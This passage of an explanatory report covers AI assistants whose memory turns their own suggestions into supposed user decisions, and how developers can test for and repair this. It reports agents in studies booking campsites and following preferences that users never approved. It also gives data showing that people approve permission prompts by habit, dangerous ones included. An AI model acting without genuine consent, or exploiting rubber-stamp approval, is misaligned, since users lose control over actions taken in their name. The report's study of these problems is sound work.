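Tracing and deletion examine guesses already in the record. To find out whether the software will add new ones, the developer can have the assistant make an unusual suggestion in a test account and have the test user ignore it. After several weeks of the usual summaries and memory updates, the test user requests a task where the suggestion would matter. Unlike AuthMem-Bench, this test covers many rounds of rewriting in the actual product.

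*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes several failures of this kind. In one, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors. The user never took up the idea, but the memory software stored it as the user's preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed the supposed preference without checking, and one justified its choice as "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads."

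In another case, the assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically whenever they became available. When the researchers added this suggestion to memory without recording that the user had never accepted it, all three agents booked. Storing more in memory can therefore make this problem worse if it includes the suggestion but not the user's response.

The test also needs suggestions that the user accepts, some with a restriction. Otherwise, software that forgets everything would pass. Finally, the developer should run the same tasks in accounts with no planted suggestion, since an agent might choose the author's reading anyway.

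If none of 100 planted suggestions comes back as a decision, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3%. A product that makes a million such suggestions a month might then turn as many as 30,000 of them into false decisions. Planting more suggestions would narrow the range, but the developer should keep using test accounts, because a planted suggestion could change what a real user wants.

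### Withholding suggestions at random

To measure influence on real users, the developer can turn off suggestions for a randomly chosen group, called a holdout. Suppose the assistant suggests adding a chart to reports. With suggestions on, users request a chart in 44% of 19,000 sessions. With suggestions off, they request one in 30% of 1,000 sessions. The gap is 14 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

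$$0.14\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.44\times0.56}{19{,}000}+\frac{0.30\times0.70}{1{,}000}}\approx 0.14\pm0.03,$$

or about 11 to 17 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding 1,000 sessions to the holdout would help far more than adding them to the main group.

Because users were randomly assigned to see suggestions or not, the groups should otherwise differ little, so the suggestions probably caused the gap. At least 14 of every 44 requests in the main group, about a third, would not have happened without the suggestions.

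This shows influence, but not which figure reflects what users would want after thinking about it. The 14-point gap could come from users who had forgotten that the assistant could make charts and were glad of the reminder, or from users who accepted a chart they merely tolerated. The 30% may not reflect users' independent views, since people in the holdout could have picked up the idea from earlier sessions. The developer can learn more by asking both groups a neutral question a week later and checking whether they kept the charts. The developer still has to judge whether a view formed after a reminder should count for more than one formed without it.

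The interval above also treats every session as independent. If each user has ten sessions that are moderately correlated (0.2), the interval widens to about 9 to 19 points. Assigning whole users to the holdout is usually better than assigning single sessions, because someone who sees the suggestion on Monday may repeat the request on Tuesday with suggestions off, which would make the influence look smaller than it is.

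### Correcting model labels with human answers

Developers often have many thousands of model-written labels but can pay for only a few hundred human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. People label a random sample, the model labels the same sample, and the average difference between them corrects the model's result for the whole collection:

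$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's label, $N$ is the number of items that only the model labeled, and $n$ is the number that people labeled too, with answers $Y_i$. Suppose the model's labels show 80% of users preferring version A of a report. In the human sample, people prefer A 62% of the time and the model predicts 78%. The corrected estimate is

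$$0.80-(0.78-0.62)=0.64.$$

This is the human figure of 62% plus 2 points, because the model's estimate of support for A was slightly higher in the large collection than in the sample.

The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. With 500 human labels, 100,000 model labels, and a model that disagrees with people on 20% of items, the margin of error is about 3.7 points. The human labels alone would give 4.3 points, so the model's labels are worth about 170 extra human ones.

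If the model disagrees with people on 40% of items, the margin rises to 5.4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. Here the weight would be about 0.1, so the estimate would stay very close to the human figure.

The method requires the human sample and the large collection to be independent random draws from the same population. People who clicked a feedback button may differ from everyone else, and a correction based on them would then be wrong for the others. The model must also not have learned from the human labels used to correct it, or it will look more accurate than it is. For developers who have no other labels, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that trains the model on some of the labels and corrects it with the rest, in rotation.

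The formula also assumes that people's answers are correct. If a quarter of the annotators secretly copied the model's label, the "human" figure would be 66% and the corrected estimate 68%. If users answered after seeing the assistant's suggestion, the method would estimate their views after any influence from that suggestion. Users in the holdout are therefore a good source of human answers.

### What variety can reveal

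If a model's guesses are replacing what users want, users' requests may become more alike. A developer can track this with the entropy of the requests' topics, which is highest when all topics are equally common. A developer can also use Jaccard distance, which compares the topics of two conversations. It is one minus the fraction of their combined topics that appear in both. If one conversation covers budgets and charts and another covers charts and travel, they share one topic out of three, so the distance is 2/3.

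Both measures treat "charts" and "graphs" as completely different topics. For *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) therefore arranged millions of concepts in a tree, with broad groups at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. They define lineage diversity as

$$D=1-\frac{\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log|T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts $u$ and $v$. If every pair is unrelated, $D$ is 1, and if all the concepts are identical, it is 0. In a tree of 10,000 concepts where every pair falls within a branch of 100, it is 0.5.

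Variety can fall without a collapsed signal, because people may have found a few uses that work well for them, or different people may have joined. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed nearly 12,000 people using Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individuals changed very little, while the user population changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently from earlier users.

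Steady variety doesn't prove that the signal is intact either. As with the quick and thorough reports, an assistant could change equal numbers of minds in each direction and leave the variety unchanged. A model can also fill a record with guesses that are as varied as real wishes.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and stays dominant. They propose that chatbots could cause it by learning beliefs from users, repeating them back, and then learning from users again. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its view already includes theirs, so they count their own beliefs twice.

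Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief, $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the AI's, and $N-1$ the number of people. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

the group never settles on the truth, however many measurements it makes. With 100 people, both weights need only be above 0.1. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. The condition looks easy to meet with millions of users, but the AI may give each person less weight as their number grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

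They then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5, so there was no consistent trend.

Stronger evidence came from the three dates when the website switched to a newer model version. On the main measure, variety turned downward at each switch. The researchers also analyzed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals. In that analysis, all six measures pointed to less variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure wasn't ($p=0.07$).

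Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and acknowledge that they don't know why variety dropped. A new version might answer differently or attract different tasks without having learned anything from users' earlier messages. Their argument also assumes that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general, though not that OpenAI trained on these particular conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson give reasons to doubt the resemblance. Compared with Bing Copilot, WildChat had far more expert users and many requests that looked automated. Qiu and colleagues had removed 97,809 conversations because they looked automated, but that doesn't make the remaining users typical.

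They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted another copy about four controversial topics. Opinions converged near one extreme every time. Since every participant was a language model, the result may reflect how models behave more than how people do.

The loop Qiu and colleagues describe is plausible, and the data give some reason to look for it but don't establish that it is happening. They call for randomized experiments. AI companies could run these with holdouts, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies for some people.

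### Restoring the record

When the tests reveal a problem, the developer should first quarantine the untraceable entries. The assistant may still treat them as guesses, but it must not treat them as permission to act. The developer shouldn't delete them, because Liu and Zhao found that missing memories damaged later answers, as distorted ones did. The quarantine also has to cover anything derived from those entries, such as the evidence from Ruth's year of aisle-seat bookings.

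The software can then rebuild the record from the original messages, not the old summaries. Of the 40 notes about Ruth imagined earlier, it could restore the six that an auditor traced to her own words. The other 34 would stay in quarantine, and the assistant could ask Ruth about them when they mattered.

The question should be open. "Who should get the March report?" lets Ruth answer without seeing the old guess, while "Shall I send it to the whole team, as usual?" suggests an answer and implies that she has chosen it before. A form with the team already selected has the same problem. Open questions take more effort and can produce vague replies such as "the usual people", so the assistant may still need to show her the resulting list before sending anything.

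Repairing a trained model takes fresh human data, and mixing a little of it into the old data won't be enough. Suppose 10,000 model-written labels overstate support for version A by 16 points. After the developer adds 1,000 accurate human labels, the combined data still overstate it by 14.5 points. The human labels alone would avoid this bias, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A developer who can't discard the old labels should at least use the human sample to correct the old labels' average, then train on the corrected proportions.

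Users' comments during conversations are an easy source of fresh data, but a noisy one. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a stronger model wrote new responses after users had complained about the originals. A reward model that could see the users' feedback scored responses written with that feedback above responses written from scratch only 44% of the time. When the reward model couldn't see the feedback, the figure fell to 9%.

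The scoring may be partly at fault. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also reports that a model judge preferred versions made without the user's feedback. A developer who filters human feedback through such a judge could discard the information that the old data lacked. It would be safer to ask the people who complained whether the new response solved their problem.

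### When to ask again

An assistant that asked about every quarantined guess would be tiresome, so it needs a rule. The simplest is the one already applied to Ruth's email, which is to ask when the chance of error times the loss exceeds the cost of asking. If $p$ is the probability that the guess is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong and $c$ the cost of a question, the assistant should ask when

$$(1-p)L>c.$$

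Suppose a wrong email carries a loss of 50 and a question carries a loss of 1. At a belief of 0.70, the expected loss from sending the email is 15, so the assistant should ask. At the double-counted belief of 0.995, the expected loss appears to be only 0.25, so it wouldn't ask.

This rule assumes that the user's answer is always right. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds a chance $\varepsilon$ that it is wrong. In the same notation, the assistant should ask when

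$$1-p>\frac{c}{L}+\varepsilon.$$

If Ruth misreads one question in twenty, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07, and asking is worthwhile when the belief is below 0.93 instead of 0.98. The formula holds only if she is as likely to say "yes" when she means "no" as to say "no" when she means "yes", which isn't true of someone who approves everything.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general rule for choosing among several actions and questions. Their method estimates the value of the best action now and after each possible answer, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But the model supplied its own probabilities, so one that had mistaken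 its guesses for the user's words would still ask too few questions.

Under this rule, a question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark around this point. It uses ordinary optimization software to calculate how much worse a plan could be if the agent never learned a given fact. Some of the facts make no difference to the plan, so an agent gets no credit merely for asking a sensible-sounding question.

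Clarifying the goal also helps most when it happens early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and gave it back at different points, in more than 6,000 runs. In one set of tasks, when the goal was unclear, an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time with no clarification, 78% when it came a tenth of the way through, and 50% when it came 30% of the way through. By 70%, clarification no longer helped. Information about which data to use kept its value for longer, until about the halfway point.

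When the agents could decide whether to ask questions, how often they asked varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Before asking, an agent can look for the answer in existing records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. If the answer is in the records with probability $p$, and each search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

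$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the chance is 30% for the first search, 17% for the second and 8% for the third, so it soon becomes better to ask. An agent can also keep searching while its question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In simulations, a policy based on all the agents' needs together cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

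Wang and colleagues assume that a successful search always finds the right answer. In a collapsed record, an agent might find the entry "User wants the March report sent to the whole team" and withdraw a question that Ruth urgently needed to see. For decisions like this, the agent should search only the messages Ruth typed.

### People who approve by habit

Asking helps only if the user considers the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those actions are probably safe. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more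 prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that replaces most of these prompts with an automated check, which stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. The check may well protect users better than prompts do, but it can only predict whether Ruth wants her report sent.

The testers' results give a rough idea of how little evidence a habitual approval provides. Suppose Ruth approves 97% of the emails she wants sent and 86.4% of those she doesn't, the rate at which the testers approved dangerous commands. Her "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.864 = 1.12, which raises the assistant's belief from 0.70 to only 0.72. The expected loss is still nearly 14, even though Ruth gave the approval herself.

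*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary work. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

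Some users also report approving permission requests with little care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

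Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Salerno and colleagues report that people who set their own rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than people who approved each action or relied on an automated check. The people who wrote rules had set most of them to "ask", and then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked.

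Asking larger questions less often may work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users do seem to read them. Ruth's assistant could show her one plan that lists the recipients by name, instead of separate prompts to open the report, attach it and send it.

Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue. If Ruth clicks "Allow" on forty emails in a row, the memory software should record forty approvals, each for a particular email. An entry reading "User is happy for the assistant to send email without asking" would be another guess, and it might lead the assistant not to ask next time.
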